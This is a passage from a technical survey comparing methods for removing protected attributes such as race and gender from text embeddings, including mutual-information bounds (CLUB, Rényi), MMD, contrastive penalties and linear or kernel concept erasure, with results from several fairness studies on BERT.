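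Their experiments also give some reason to doubt that the direction of the bound matters as much as the theory suggests. When they trained image classifiers to transfer from ordinary handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, accuracy was 93.7% with CLUB, 88.4% with MINE, which is a lower bound, and about 76% with each of two other upper bounds, one of which was numerically unstable. In another test, on handwritten digits, the true conditional distribution was known, and CLUB did slightly better with a network in place of that distribution (1.10% errors) than with the distribution itself (1.12%).

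### Adding the network's error back

Colombo and colleagues (2021) derive a bound that includes the network's error. To derive it, they bound H(S) from above and H(S|Z) from below.

Let q̄(s) be the network's average prediction over all embeddings. Like any other distribution, it has a cross-entropy no smaller than the true entropy, so

H(S) ≤ average of −log q̄(S)

For the other term, the network's cross-entropy CE exceeds H(S|Z) by its KL error, as in the analysis of the adversary, so H(S|Z) = CE − KL. Subtracting gives

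I(Z;S) ≤ average of −log q̄(S) − CE + KL

The bound holds for every network. For example, a network that always predicts 50/50 has an average prediction of ½, so the first term is 1 bit and cancels with the cross-entropy. If the embedding reveals the group completely, the KL divergence is 1 bit, so the bound is also 1 bit, which is correct.

Colombo and colleagues then replace KL with the Rényi divergence, a family of divergences indexed by a number α:

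D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log(average of R^(α−1)), where R = p(s|z)/q(s|z)

The average is over matched pairs. D_α approaches KL as α approaches 1 and never decreases as α rises, so for α above 1 it is at least as large as KL and the bound still holds, though it is somewhat looser. The appendix by Colombo and colleagues prints this step with the inequality reversed. Suppose half the texts reveal their group completely, the other half reveal nothing, and the network always outputs 50/50. The MI and the bound with KL are both 0.5 bits, while the bound with α = 1.5 is 0.54 bits. Colombo and colleagues try α = 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and use the penalty weight λ to control how strongly training hides the attribute.

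The correction also removes the encoder's reward for making the network's predictions confidently wrong. Such errors raise CE, but they raise KL by the same amount unless the MI has changed. With the exact KL, the corrected estimate equals the MI plus any mismatch between the network's average prediction and the true group shares.

However, R contains the unknown p(s|z), so computing the correction exactly would require already knowing what the bound is meant to estimate. Colombo and colleagues instead train a critic, a second network that learns to distinguish real pairs from pairs whose label comes from q, and convert its output into an estimate of R. They call the result a surrogate because it may no longer be a strict bound. An untrained critic can't tell the pairs apart, so it estimates R as 1 and the correction as zero. Combined with an untrained classifier that predicts 50/50, this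 gives an MI estimate of zero even for an embedding that fully reveals the protected attribute. A trained critic may detect information that the classifier misses, but only if the two networks don't miss the same information.

### The inner loop and its resemblance to adversarial training

An auxiliary network that was accurate for one encoder becomes outdated when the encoder changes. Training with CLUB therefore alternates between two updates:

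1. Encode a batch, and update q to predict the group labels from the embeddings.
2. Compute CLUB with the new q, and update the encoder to lower it along with the task loss.

Colombo and colleagues use the nested loop described earlier, and update the group classifier, the critic and the task classifier in its inner part.

This is very close to adversarial training, since the group classifier learns exactly what an adversary learns. Only the encoder's loss is different, and for a balanced attribute with two values the difference is small. In that case the average over shuffled pairs gives both labels equal weight, so CLUB simplifies to

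CLUB = ½ · average of log [q(correct group|z) / q(other group|z)]

Minimising CLUB therefore lowers the log-odds the classifier gives to the correct group. In the earlier one-number example, with z = 0.5 and an adversary weight of 2, the reversed gradient lowered z to about 0.45 in one step, while CLUB lowers it to 0.40. When the classifier is unsure, as it is near the point where the groups meet, the two methods take the same step, so CLUB also circles that point without settling there.

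CLUB has the same degeneracy as adversarial training because log-odds have no lower limit. If the encoder makes the classifier assign the correct group a probability of one in a thousand, the CLUB estimate is about −5 bits. This is easy to notice, though, because true MI is never negative.

The method of Colombo and colleagues still trains a classifier to predict the group while training the encoder against it, although they say that it does not require adversarial training. It also adds a second network that must be updated as the encoder changes. The correction term is an improvement, provided that the critic is accurate. The method of Moyer and colleagues is more accurately described as non-adversarial, because its encoder and decoder are both trained to improve reconstruction, so one loss can train them together without an inner loop.

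Cheng and colleagues speed up CLUB by drawing one random partner from the batch for each embedding instead of using every pair. This saves time when both variables are long vectors, but saves little with group labels, because the classifier already outputs the probability of every label in one pass. With group labels, random partners only add noise to the estimate.

### Do the known limits on estimating MI apply?

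Several papers show that MI is hard to estimate from samples. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove that if a procedure gives a lower bound with 99% confidence for every distribution, its output from N ≥ 50 samples almost never exceeds 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). They explain that, for estimators like MINE, rare pairs can dominate the average of exp(T). A pair with a probability of 1 in N has at least a 25% chance of being absent from the sample, so a cautious estimate has to allow for such pairs. They also found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

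In *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, Song and Ermon (2019) show that the noise in MINE can grow exponentially with the MI. Even when the network has learned the ideal T, the average over n shuffled pairs has a variance of at least

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the MI in nats. With 64 pairs and an MI of 10 nats, the variance is at least 344, for a quantity whose true average is 1.

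These limits hardly matter for a protected attribute with two values. MI can't exceed the attribute's entropy, which for balanced groups is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. That is well below McAllester and Stratos's limit of about 29 nats for the 160,000 training tweets in DIAL. When the attribute is fully readable, Song and Ermon's formula gives a minimum variance of 1/64, which is also the maximum because the ratio being averaged, p(s|z)/p(s), never exceeds 2.

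Noise still matters when the MI is small. If every embedding allows a guess that is right 56% of the time, the MI is 0.007 nats. In a batch of 64, the shuffled average has a standard deviation of 0.015, about twice the MI. As with MMD, training can average over many batches, but a single low estimate is weak evidence that the MI is low.

Song and Ermon also checked whether estimators satisfy basic properties of MI, such as being zero for independent variables. No estimator passed every test on images. Those that model probability distributions did poorly when MI was low, while those that learn to distinguish matched from shuffled pairs did poorly when it was high. An encoder that hides an attribute well produces embeddings that have low MI with that attribute, so these results favour classifier-based penalties over reconstruction-based ones.

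In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared classical, classifier-based and generative estimators of mutual information (MI) and found "no universal winner". They describe the limitations of classifier-based estimators as a problem mainly when the MI is large, but they also list sensitivity to small amounts of noise, which does apply here. If the groups sit at +0.01 and −0.01, the MI is 1 bit, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cuts it to about 0.007 bits. A network that can't resolve such small differences will miss the attribute, so an encoder can lower the estimate by shrinking the embeddings without changing the true MI.

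The tests in which CLUB looked accurate are also of limited use here, because Cheng and colleagues ran them on simulated Gaussian data with mutual information between 2 and 10 nats. For a balanced binary attribute, mutual information is at most 0.69 nats.

The main danger is therefore that the auxiliary network misses information. In the example where each group occupies two opposite corners of a square, CLUB with a linear classifier is zero, as the adversary's bound was. Nonlinear networks can miss information too. CLUB with one of Akbari and colleagues' neural probes would presumably have been close to zero on the embeddings where those probes failed and a support vector machine succeeded.

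### FairFil

In *FairFil* (2021), Cheng et al. apply CLUB to a pretrained sentence encoder. They leave BERT unchanged and train a one-layer network, the filter, to transform its embeddings. For each training sentence, they make a copy with the gendered words swapped, so "he is good at playing his basketball" becomes "she is good at playing her basketball". The loss has two terms. A contrastive term makes the filtered embeddings of a sentence and its copy easy to match with each other and hard to match with those of other sentences. A CLUB term reduces the MI between the filtered embedding and the embedding of a gendered word in the sentence.

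They measured bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which checks, for instance, whether sentences with male names are more similar to sentences about careers than sentences with female names are. An effect size of zero means no difference. The table shows the average absolute effect size over six tests, for plain BERT and for BERT fine-tuned on each of three tasks.

| Model | Unfiltered | Filter without CLUB | Filter with CLUB |
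|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 0.354 | 0.179 | 0.150 |
| Fine-tuned on sentiment | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| Fine-tuned on grammatical acceptability | 0.181 | 0.141 | 0.120 |
| Fine-tuned on question answering | 0.365 | 0.266 | 0.222 |

The CLUB term helped every time, but most of the reduction in bias came from the swapped sentences, which accounted for 86% of it on pretrained BERT. The filter with CLUB lowered task accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points, less than Sent-Debias, an earlier method that subtracts bias directions from the embeddings.

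These results provide little evidence about leakage, because SEAT compares average similarities on simple template sentences, and Cheng and colleagues did not train a probe to predict gender. Some effect sizes also increased, which the averages don't show. For example, after fine-tuning on sentiment, the effect size for the career and family topics rose from 0.010 to 0.377 on the test with gendered terms.

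A more basic limitation is FairFil's assumption that bias comes only from the listed gendered words. Its CLUB term targets those words instead of a group label. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted such words from biographies, and their classifiers could still predict gender. FairFil has no term to remove that remaining information.

### CLINIC

In *A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2023) try to penalise MI without an auxiliary network. Their method, CLINIC, aims to reduce I(Z;S|Y), the information Z carries about the group S once the task label Y is known, so ideally Z and S are independent within each class. They argue that penalising I(Z;S) also removes information about the task when Y and S overlap.

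For each text in a batch, CLINIC picks "positives", which have the same task label but come from the other group, and "negatives", which have a different task label. One version takes negatives from both groups, and another only from the text's own group. The score for text i is

Cᵢ = average over positives of zᵢ·zₚ/τₚ − log(sum over negatives of exp(zᵢ·zₙ/τₙ))

and the penalty is minus the sum of these scores. The two temperatures τₚ and τₙ set the strength of each part. Training pulls together texts that share a task label across groups, and pushes apart texts with different task labels.

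The penalty is sensible, but its connection with I(Z;S|Y) is weak. Colombo and colleagues prove that lowering it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between embeddings from the two groups that share a task label. They take this as a guarantee that the penalty approximates I(Z;S|Y). But two variables can have high mutual information and completely different distributions, for example if one is always the negative of the other. The theorem therefore puts no upper limit on how much the embedding reveals about S.

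Like MMD with a linear kernel, the first term of Cᵢ also can't distinguish groups whose embeddings have the same mean but differently shaped distributions. This is because, averaged over a group, the term is the inner product of the two groups' mean embeddings within a task label, divided by τₚ. If the embeddings all have length 1, maximising the term eventually forces every text with a given task label to the same point, which hides the group but also discards everything except the task label.

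The table shows percent accuracy for BERT on DIAL, with race as the protected attribute. Each row uses the best settings Colombo and colleagues found for that method.

| Training | Sentiment | Race probe | Mention | Race probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 76.2 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 79.1 |
| Adversary | 74.8 | 72.7 | 82.6 | 74.6 |
| Rényi bound | 74.5 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 55.0 |
| Contrastive penalty without task labels | 74.5 | 66.8 | 76.6 | 66.6 |
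| CLINIC, negatives from both groups | 73.5 | 58.3 | 81.6 | 52.0 |
| CLINIC, negatives from own group | 75.1 | 69.4 | 75.0 | 50.0 |

CLINIC with negatives from both groups does best overall. On the mention task, it removes nearly all the race information the probe could find, and accuracy falls by 1.1 points. On the sentiment task, the probe still beats chance by 8.3 points. The probe was a single small network, so these results are lower bounds on leakage.

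The researchers interpret CLINIC's advantage over the penalty that doesn't use task labels as evidence for minimising I(Z;S|Y) instead of I(Z;S). That argument doesn't fit DIAL, which is balanced so that race and task label are independent. Under independence, I(Z;S|Y) is never smaller than I(Z;S), and hiding race need not remove any task information, so the overlap that motivates CLINIC doesn't exist. A more likely explanation is that CLINIC's penalty also trains the encoder to separate the task labels. With a recurrent encoder, adding the penalty raised sentiment accuracy from 62.7% to 79.9%, which is higher than BERT's 76.2% without a penalty. An improvement that large suggests that the task-only network was poorly trained.

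On Trustpilot reviews, CLINIC lowered the scores of probes for age and gender to 50%. But the probes scored at most 53.8% without any penalty, and adversarial training also lowered their scores to 50%.

With CLINIC, a BERT training epoch took 18% less time than with the Rényi bound and 9% less than with an adversary. Colombo and colleagues call CLINIC parameter-free because it has no auxiliary network to train, but it still needs some tuning. Setting τₚ too low made the embeddings useless for the task. On DIAL's sentiment task, a smaller version of BERT had poor accuracy unless batches contained more than about 300 texts.

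## Accuracy and leakage when the three penalties are compared

Each penalty can leave information about the attribute in the embeddings for different reasons, and theory doesn't show which leaves the least. Finding out requires experiments that train encoders with each penalty on the same texts. Two such comparisons reached opposite conclusions about whether MMD or adversarial training works better. Both used small recurrent networks or BERT, which dates from 2018, so their results are for older models.

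### Adversarial training against two MI estimates

Colombo and colleagues (2021) compared adversarial training with CLUB and with their own corrected MI bounds. They trained a two-layer recurrent encoder from scratch on 160,000 DIAL tweets, for both sentiment and mention prediction, at increasing values of λ. After each run, they trained a new two-layer probe to predict race.

Adversarial training failed at λ above 5, where the adversary's unbounded loss outweighed the task loss. CLUB gave only two outcomes. At λ below 1, probe accuracy was around 60% and task accuracy hardly changed. With stronger removal, probe accuracy fell to about 50%, but the embeddings kept few features useful for the task. The corrected bounds, one with the KL divergence and one with the Rényi divergence, also allowed results between these two. They reduced probe accuracy to chance while lowering task accuracy by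 about 5%.

Those intermediate settings would matter to an engineer who can accept losing one or two points of accuracy but not five. The result looks fragile, though, because Colombo and a partly new team got worse results a year later when they ran the Rényi bound on the same two tasks with a similar recurrent encoder. In their main table, the race probe still scores 56.3% on the sentiment encoder and 55.7% on the mention encoder, and mention accuracy is 7.5 points lower than without a penalty. On mentions, the bound therefore reduced accuracy more than in 2021, and the probe scored higher. The second team trained for 30,000 updates instead of 100,000, at a tenth of the learning rate, and used a deeper probe. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

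### The main three-way test

That second paper is the main comparison of all three families. Colombo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on DIAL with seven different penalties, including an adversary, the Rényi bound and MMD with a Gaussian kernel. They trained a separate model at each λ (0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10) and measured leakage using a probe with three hidden layers. The groups are equal in size, so chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent at the λ they report for each penalty.

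| Penalty | Sentiment | Race probe | Mention | Race probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 76.7 | 81.7 | 79.1 |
| Adversary | 74.9 | 72.3 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Rényi bound on MI | 74.5 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 55.0 |
| MMD | 71.0 | 56.2 | 80.0 | 52.4 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 73.8 | 54.3 | 78.4 | 52.3 |

MMD reduced leakage far more than the adversary did. On the sentiment task, it removed 77% of the probe's advantage over chance, compared with 16% for the adversary. On the mention task, it removed 92%, compared with 13%. MMD also did better than the Rényi bound on the mention task, with task accuracy 5.1 points higher and leakage 2.6 points lower.

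The sentiment results are less clear, because MMD concealed more but also lowered accuracy more. Colombo and colleagues write that MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence give good protection while lowering task accuracy by less than 3%, but in their table MMD lowers accuracy by 5.2 points on sentiment and the Sinkhorn divergence lowers it by 3.3 on mentions. For each point of sentiment accuracy lost, the probe's score fell by 3.4 points with the adversary, 3.8 with the Rényi bound, 3.9 with MMD and 9.3 with the Sinkhorn divergence. MMD therefore reduced leakage much further than the adversary and the Rényi bound, but at nearly the same rate per point of accuracy lost.

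Comparing the penalties at equal leakage would be better, but the reported settings don't allow it. All the rows use λ = 0.1, except the Rényi bound on mentions, which uses 10. Colombo and colleagues also ran the adversary at 1 and 10, so presumably it did worse there. With BERT, they found that MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence shift steeply from light protection that doesn't reduce accuracy to strong protection that destroys useful features. The tested weights are a factor of ten apart, so any of the penalties could easily have a better setting between two of them.

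They also seem to have run each setting only once, since they trained 140 models for each encoder, one for each combination of seven penalties, five weights and four pairs of task and attribute. Differences of one or two points between rows could therefore be noise, but the 20-point differences between MMD and the adversary are much too large to be noise.

The later paper on CLINIC, the contrastive penalty described above, isn't an independent check, because it shares some authors with the earlier one and its figures for the adversary and the Rényi bound differ from these by at most 0.7 points. CLINIC did about as well as MMD. It was slightly better on both accuracy and leakage for mentions, and on sentiment its task accuracy was 2.5 points higher but it leaked 2.1 points more.

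### Recurrent encoders and PAN16

MMD had no clear lead when the same team used a recurrent encoder:

| Penalty | Sentiment | Race probe | Mention | Race probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 66.1 |
| Adversary | 71.9 | 56.1 | 77.0 | 55.4 |
| Rényi bound on MI | 71.6 | 56.3 | 70.0 | 55.7 |
| MMD | 70.3 | 55.7 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 70.4 | 56.5 | 77.8 | 56.8 |

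On sentiment, the four penalties ended within a point of one another in leakage, and the adversary kept the most task accuracy. On mentions, MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence did not reduce task accuracy but leaked slightly more than the adversary. The adversary's results changed the most between encoders. It removed about two-thirds of the probe's advantage with this encoder but less than a fifth with BERT, so MMD's success on BERT is partly due to the adversary's poor performance there.

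The best MMD weight, λ, also fell from 10 with the recurrent encoder to 0.1 with BERT. This is expected, because the penalty's value depends on the distances between embeddings relative to the kernel's bandwidth. λ therefore needs separate tuning for each encoder.

Colombo and colleagues recommend a different penalty for recurrent encoders, a transport distance that treats each group's embeddings as a Gaussian with uncorrelated dimensions. It brought the race probe's accuracy to 50.0% on both tasks, with task accuracy of 69.3% on sentiment and 77.6% on mentions. That would be impressive for a penalty that compares only means and variances.

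However, a probe that predicts the same group for every text also scores exactly 50.0% on balanced data, so the score could mean either that no information was left or that the probe failed to train. They write that with BERT, this distance hides race only by greatly reducing task performance. But at λ = 0.01, their table shows 72.3% sentiment accuracy and 54.2% leakage for this distance, both better than the results for MMD.

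On PAN16, with BERT predicting mentions, MMD did well again. It lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 65.0% to 51.4% and the age probe's from 65.0% to 54.4%, while task accuracy fell by 1.3 and 1.8 points. The adversary left the probes at 61.3% and 60.0%, and the Rényi bound left them at 63.9% and 62.0%, with task accuracy falling by less than a point in each case. The Sinkhorn divergence leaked about as little as MMD, but task accuracy fell by 6.3 and 6.8 points. This weakens Colombo and colleagues' advice to use it with pretrained encoders, since that advice fits their DIAL sentiment results much better than these. Their figures for gender with the recurrent encoder are best ignored, because they almost repeat the figures for race on DIAL's mention task and probably result from a copying error.

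### Whether the penalty's value predicts leakage

During training, an engineer can see the penalty's value but not the leakage, which can only be measured by training a new probe. Colombo and colleagues tested how well the penalty predicts leakage. They saved five checkpoints from each DIAL run, trained a probe on each one, and correlated the probe's accuracy with the penalty's value. The correlation was at least 0.78 for MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence, with both encoders and on both tasks, but poor for the adversary and the Rényi bound.

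This is what the theory would suggest, since MMD has no auxiliary network that can fall behind the encoder.

The correlations may still make MMD look a little more reliable than it is. Each is based on 25 checkpoints, from five penalty weights and five points in training, which range from no protection to very strong protection. The transition between the two is so steep that the checkpoints may form two clusters, which would give a high correlation even if MMD predicted nothing within either cluster. Outliers could also have weakened the adversary's correlation, since its loss has no upper limit. A falling MMD is a useful sign that training is reducing leakage, but it can't replace the probe at the end.

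### What the penalties cost to train

The difference in running time is small. Over the 10,000 updates of a BERT run, the Rényi bound takes about 12 minutes longer than MMD. It also adds about 15,000 parameters to a model of 109.6 million.

Choosing the settings takes far longer. Each BERT run took about three hours, so trying five values of λ takes fifteen hours for a single task and attribute, plus up to an hour to evaluate each model. An adversary or an MI estimator has extra settings, and trying three values of just one of them raises the fifteen hours to forty-five. MMD's bandwidth also needs some tuning, but an engineer can compute MMD at several bandwidths on one batch and discard those where it is nearly zero or has no useful gradient.

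### A comparison that favours the adversary

Hauzenberger and colleagues compared adversarial training with what they call mutual information reduction, and report that the latter gave "consistently worse bias mitigation performance". Despite the name, the formula in their paper is MMD², the squared distance between the groups' average kernel features, with a combination of several Gaussian kernels. Their experiment is therefore a second comparison of MMD with adversarial training, and its result contradicts that of the first.

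They fine-tuned BERT on the scrubbed biographies, on PAN16, and on FDCL18, a set of about 62,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. They labelled each FDCL18 tweet as African American or White American with the same dialect model used for DIAL. They repeated every experiment five times. To measure leakage, they trained five two-layer probes and took the best. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy in percent.

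| Data and attribute | Chance | No penalty | Adversary | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 50 | 67.2 | 56.9 | 61.7 |
| FDCL18, dialect | 50 | 93.0 | 84.5 | 87.3 |
| PAN16, gender | 50 | 70.4 | 52.3 | 62.2 |
| PAN16, age | 20 | 53.6 | 31.4 | 41.2 |

The adversary did better in every row, and neither method lowered task accuracy by more than 0.6 points. The dialect result is the least certain, because the adversary's score there had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs. A smaller version of BERT gave the same ranking on all four attributes.

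The gap between the adversary and MMD on FDCL18 was much wider when only a small part of the model was trained. With adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen BERT, the adversary lowered the dialect probe's accuracy from 82.1% to 65.6%, while MMD left it at 82.1%. With diff pruning, which learns a sparse set of changes to BERT's weights, the adversary lowered the probe's accuracy from 93.2% to 66.8%, and MMD lowered it to 91.8%.

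Hauzenberger and colleagues note that MMD did particularly badly on FDCL18, "where the protected attribute has more than two labels". This doesn't match the rest of their paper. The dialect model can output four categories, but they kept only two, which they list as a limitation. Their results confirm that there were two groups, since a linear erasure method brought the dialect probe down to 50.2%, and chance is 50% for two groups but 25% for four. The task itself has four labels. The only protected attribute with more than two values is age on PAN16, where they computed MMD between each of the five age bands and everyone else.

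One set of runs doesn't fit their verdict. In their method, ModDiffy, BERT learns the task while a separate sparse subnetwork, at most 1% of BERT's size, learns the changes that hide the attribute. When they trained this subnetwork on PAN16 to hide gender and age together, the adversary and MMD practically tied at the same task accuracy. The probes scored 52.3% on gender and 28.3% on age with the adversary, and 52.7% and 29.4% with MMD. With the smaller BERT, the adversary was ahead again, by 5 points on gender and almost 8 on age. So their version of MMD can hide both attributes in BERT's embeddings, but it did so in only some of the training set-ups.

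In the biographies, occupation alone predicts gender with about 62% accuracy, yet the adversary lowered the gender probe's score to 56.9% without reducing occupation accuracy. This is probably because Hauzenberger and colleagues repeated biographies in the training set until both genders were equally common within each occupation, so occupation doesn't help a probe trained on that data predict gender. The probe's score then measures what the embedding reveals about gender beyond the person's occupation, which is closer to class-conditional independence than to marginal independence.

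### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams fine-tuned BERT to predict mentions on PAN16 and tried to hide gender, so their results there are the easiest to compare. They are close to mirror images:

| Study | Penalty | Mention | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombo and colleagues | None | 87.0 | 65.0 |
| | Adversary | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| | MMD | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues | None | 93.5 | 70.4 |
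| | Adversary | 93.7 | 52.3 |
| | MMD | 93.7 | 62.2 |

The number of groups can't explain this, since both studies have two, and it doesn't explain much elsewhere either. Colombo and colleagues (2021) reported that adversarial training fails when an attribute has more than two values. They based this on a text generator that had to hide which of five categories a restaurant belonged to, where the adversary caused a breakdown at λ as low as 0.01. But Hauzenberger and colleagues' adversary worked at λ = 1 with five age bands, and beat MMD by almost 10 points. Text generation may be more fragile than classification.

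The two MMD results don't necessarily conflict. In the first study, MMD removed nearly all of the gender information and lowered task accuracy by 1.3 points, while in the second it removed less than half and didn't lower accuracy. Both results could lie on the same trade-off curve, with a weaker penalty in the second study. Hauzenberger and colleagues report only one setting of each penalty, and they could have tried a larger weight for MMD, since it didn't hurt the task.

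The kernel probably matters as well. Hauzenberger and colleagues add the MMD term to the loss unweighted, so λ is 1, ten times the value that worked with BERT in the other study. Their penalty does less despite the larger weight, so its gradient must be much smaller, which would happen if the kernels were too wide or too narrow for the embeddings. Neither paper gives a bandwidth, so readers can't check this.

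The results for adversarial training do conflict. In the first study, the adversary barely hid gender at any reported weight, while Hauzenberger and colleagues' adversaries brought the probe's accuracy down to 52.3% without reducing task accuracy. Hauzenberger and colleagues used five adversaries together, which had also helped in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. They also trained for much longer, about 50,000 updates on PAN16 compared with 10,000. The shorter training also hurt task accuracy, which was 6.5 points lower in the first study even without a penalty. An adversary has to learn to predict gender before it can help the encoder hide it, so short training probably hurts adversarial training more than it hurts MMD.

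The probes may have slightly biased each comparison. Hauzenberger and colleagues gave their probes the same architecture as their adversaries, two layers with a tanh activation, so they tested the encoder against the kind of classifier it was trained to fool. A kernel-based probe might have found more leakage. In the other study, the encoder trained with MMD may have shrunk its embeddings, which can mislead a probe. Neither paper mentions rescaling the embeddings.

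The adversary in the 2022 study looks like a weak baseline, and MMD in the other study looks undertuned. A method can do poorly just because it was trained badly, so each method's good results are better evidence of what it can do, provided the probe is sound. Those results suggest that both MMD and adversarial training can bring a neural probe close to chance on BERT embeddings with little loss of main-task accuracy. The evidence doesn't show that either is better when both are tuned well. Testing that would require sweeping λ finely for both, repeating each run, rescaling the embeddings and testing them with several kinds of probe.

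The Rényi bound has less support. It was never clearly ahead in the 2022 comparison, even though some of the researchers who ran the comparison had invented the bound and had a strong incentive to tune it well.

### A Wasserstein penalty and a newer embedding model

*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and includes an embedding model from 2024, but it doesn't compare the three families. It uses a penalty called the Wasserstein dependency measure. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues freeze the language model and train two small networks on its embeddings, first one to predict the protected attribute and then one to predict the task label. The penalty takes pairs of hidden vectors, one from each network, and measures the transport distance between matched pairs, which come from the same text, and shuffled pairs. The distance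 is zero if the task network's vector carries no information about the attribute network's vector.

The measure resembles MI but uses a transport distance instead of the KL divergence. Like MI, it needs an auxiliary network, here a critic that estimates the distance. Training the critic adds an inner loop, which MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence don't have. On the biographies, the critic trains on 20 batches for every 5 that the task network trains on.

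The baselines include adversarial training, linear erasure, several ways of rebalancing the training data and a contrastive method, but no MMD or MI penalty. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, the gender probe scored 98.0% without a penalty and 96.5% with the Wasserstein measure. It scored 88.6% with adversarial training, although that version also fine-tuned BERT, and 76.3% with the contrastive method. On tweets labelled by dialect, the Wasserstein measure lowered the probe's score only from 87.9% to 86.9%, while the contrastive method lowered it to 54.2% with slightly higher task accuracy.

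Part of the reason is that Leteno and colleagues chose their settings for accuracy and equal treatment of the groups, not for low leakage. When they raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 100, the gender probe's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 77.7%, while occupation accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. A larger weight helped much less on the tweets. The probe's accuracy never fell below 81.1%, and at a weight of 100 it was back up to 83.0%, while sentiment accuracy had dropped from 75.2% to 67.9%. As with MMD, the task network can lower this penalty just by shrinking its vectors.

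The newer model, SFR-Embedding-2_R, is built on the language model Mistral and led a public ranking of embedding models in July 2024. Its embeddings have 4,096 numbers, compared with BERT's 768. The table shows the balanced accuracy for predicting occupation and the gender probe's accuracy on the biographies, both in percent.

| Training | Occupation | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.5 | 97.9 |
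| Adversary | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Adversary, rebalanced data | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| Wasserstein measure | 85.2 | 97.8 |

The better embeddings raised occupation accuracy by about 3 points over BERT's, but gender could be predicted from them just as well. The Wasserstein measure removed practically none of the gender information. The adversary removed some, but its probe score had a standard deviation of 8 points over five runs, so adversarial training was still unstable with a newer model. Leteno and colleagues did not fine-tune the embedding model, and the small network on top had to remove gender information from embeddings of biographies that probably still contained pronouns. This is a harder test than using scrubbed text, as Hauzenberger and colleagues did. The study did not test MMD or an MI penalty, so how well either would work on these embeddings is unknown.

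## Kernel penalties on frozen embeddings

Leteno and colleagues left the embedding model unchanged and tried to remove gender from its output. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that many users have no other choice because they lack the model's weights or the computing power to fine-tune it.

A small network transforms the frozen embedding E into an output Z, and an MMD or HSIC penalty applies to Z as before. But the same stored vectors often serve several tasks, some not yet chosen, so there may be no task loss. The network could then hide the attribute perfectly by giving every text the same output, so something else has to prevent this. The methods below differ mainly in how they prevent it. Supervised erasure uses task labels, while unsupervised erasure uses only the embeddings and the group labels.

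### What linear erasure leaves behind

The simplest methods need no penalty. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change to the embeddings that makes their covariance with the attribute zero. If the group of every text is known, the formula is

Z = E − Σ_ES Σ_SS⁺ (S − average of S)

where Σ_ES is the covariance between embedding and group label, Σ_SS is the covariance of the label with itself and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. This is what remains of the embedding after a linear regression on the label, shifted to keep the overall average. With two groups, it moves both groups' averages to the overall average.

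The usual version doesn't need labels for new texts. It rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance, deletes the part that covaries with the label, and undoes the rescaling. With two groups, it deletes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Logistic regression can then learn nothing about the group from the embeddings.

Deleting one direction out of 768 leaves plenty of information about the attribute for other probes to use. In the earlier example, group 0 is at 0 and group 1 is split evenly between −1 and +1. The groups' averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and a nonlinear probe can still recover the attribute perfectly.

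Real embeddings behave similarly. INLP, the method in *Null It Out*, repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the attribute and deletes the direction it uses. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, applied INLP to frozen BERT embeddings of the biographies. A neural-network probe's accuracy on gender fell only from 99.6% to 94.9%. On FastText embeddings, which are sums of word vectors, it fell from 98.9% to 67.4%.

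Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, took word embeddings and removed the directions that covary most with gender. With two directions removed, a linear classifier scored 50.2% at predicting gender, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict it with thirty removed. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) acknowledges the same limitation in its method, which trains a projection against a linear classifier.

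### Linear erasure inside a kernel's feature space

Shao and colleagues' kSAL extends linear erasure by mapping each embedding to its kernel features φ(E) and erasing there, since a flat boundary in the feature space can be curved in the embedding space. On the word vectors, removing two directions lowered the accuracy of gender prediction to 44.5% with a polynomial kernel and 50.2% with a Gaussian one. However, each test used the same kernel as the erasure.

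The three-point example shows why another probe can still succeed. With a Gaussian kernel, group 0's average feature vector is φ(0), and group 1's is m, the midpoint between φ(−1) and φ(1). Linear erasure deletes the direction φ(0) − m, which sends φ(0) and m to the same place, so group 0 now sits halfway between the two halves of group 1. Those halves are as far apart as before because φ(1) − φ(−1) is at right angles to the deleted direction. The erased points therefore have the same arrangement as the original three. Logistic regression on the erased features does no better than a constant guess, but a probe that measures distance from the midpoint classifies every point correctly.

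Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes information only with respect to a particular class of classifiers. Akbari and colleagues make the same objection to *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), which trains a projection against a linear classifier in the feature space. They add that such erasure would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian.

An MMD or HSIC penalty on Z avoids this failure because it applies the kernel after erasure. If the erased points still lie on a line with group 0 in the middle, the penalty is above zero and training continues.

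### LEOPARD, FaRM and KRaM

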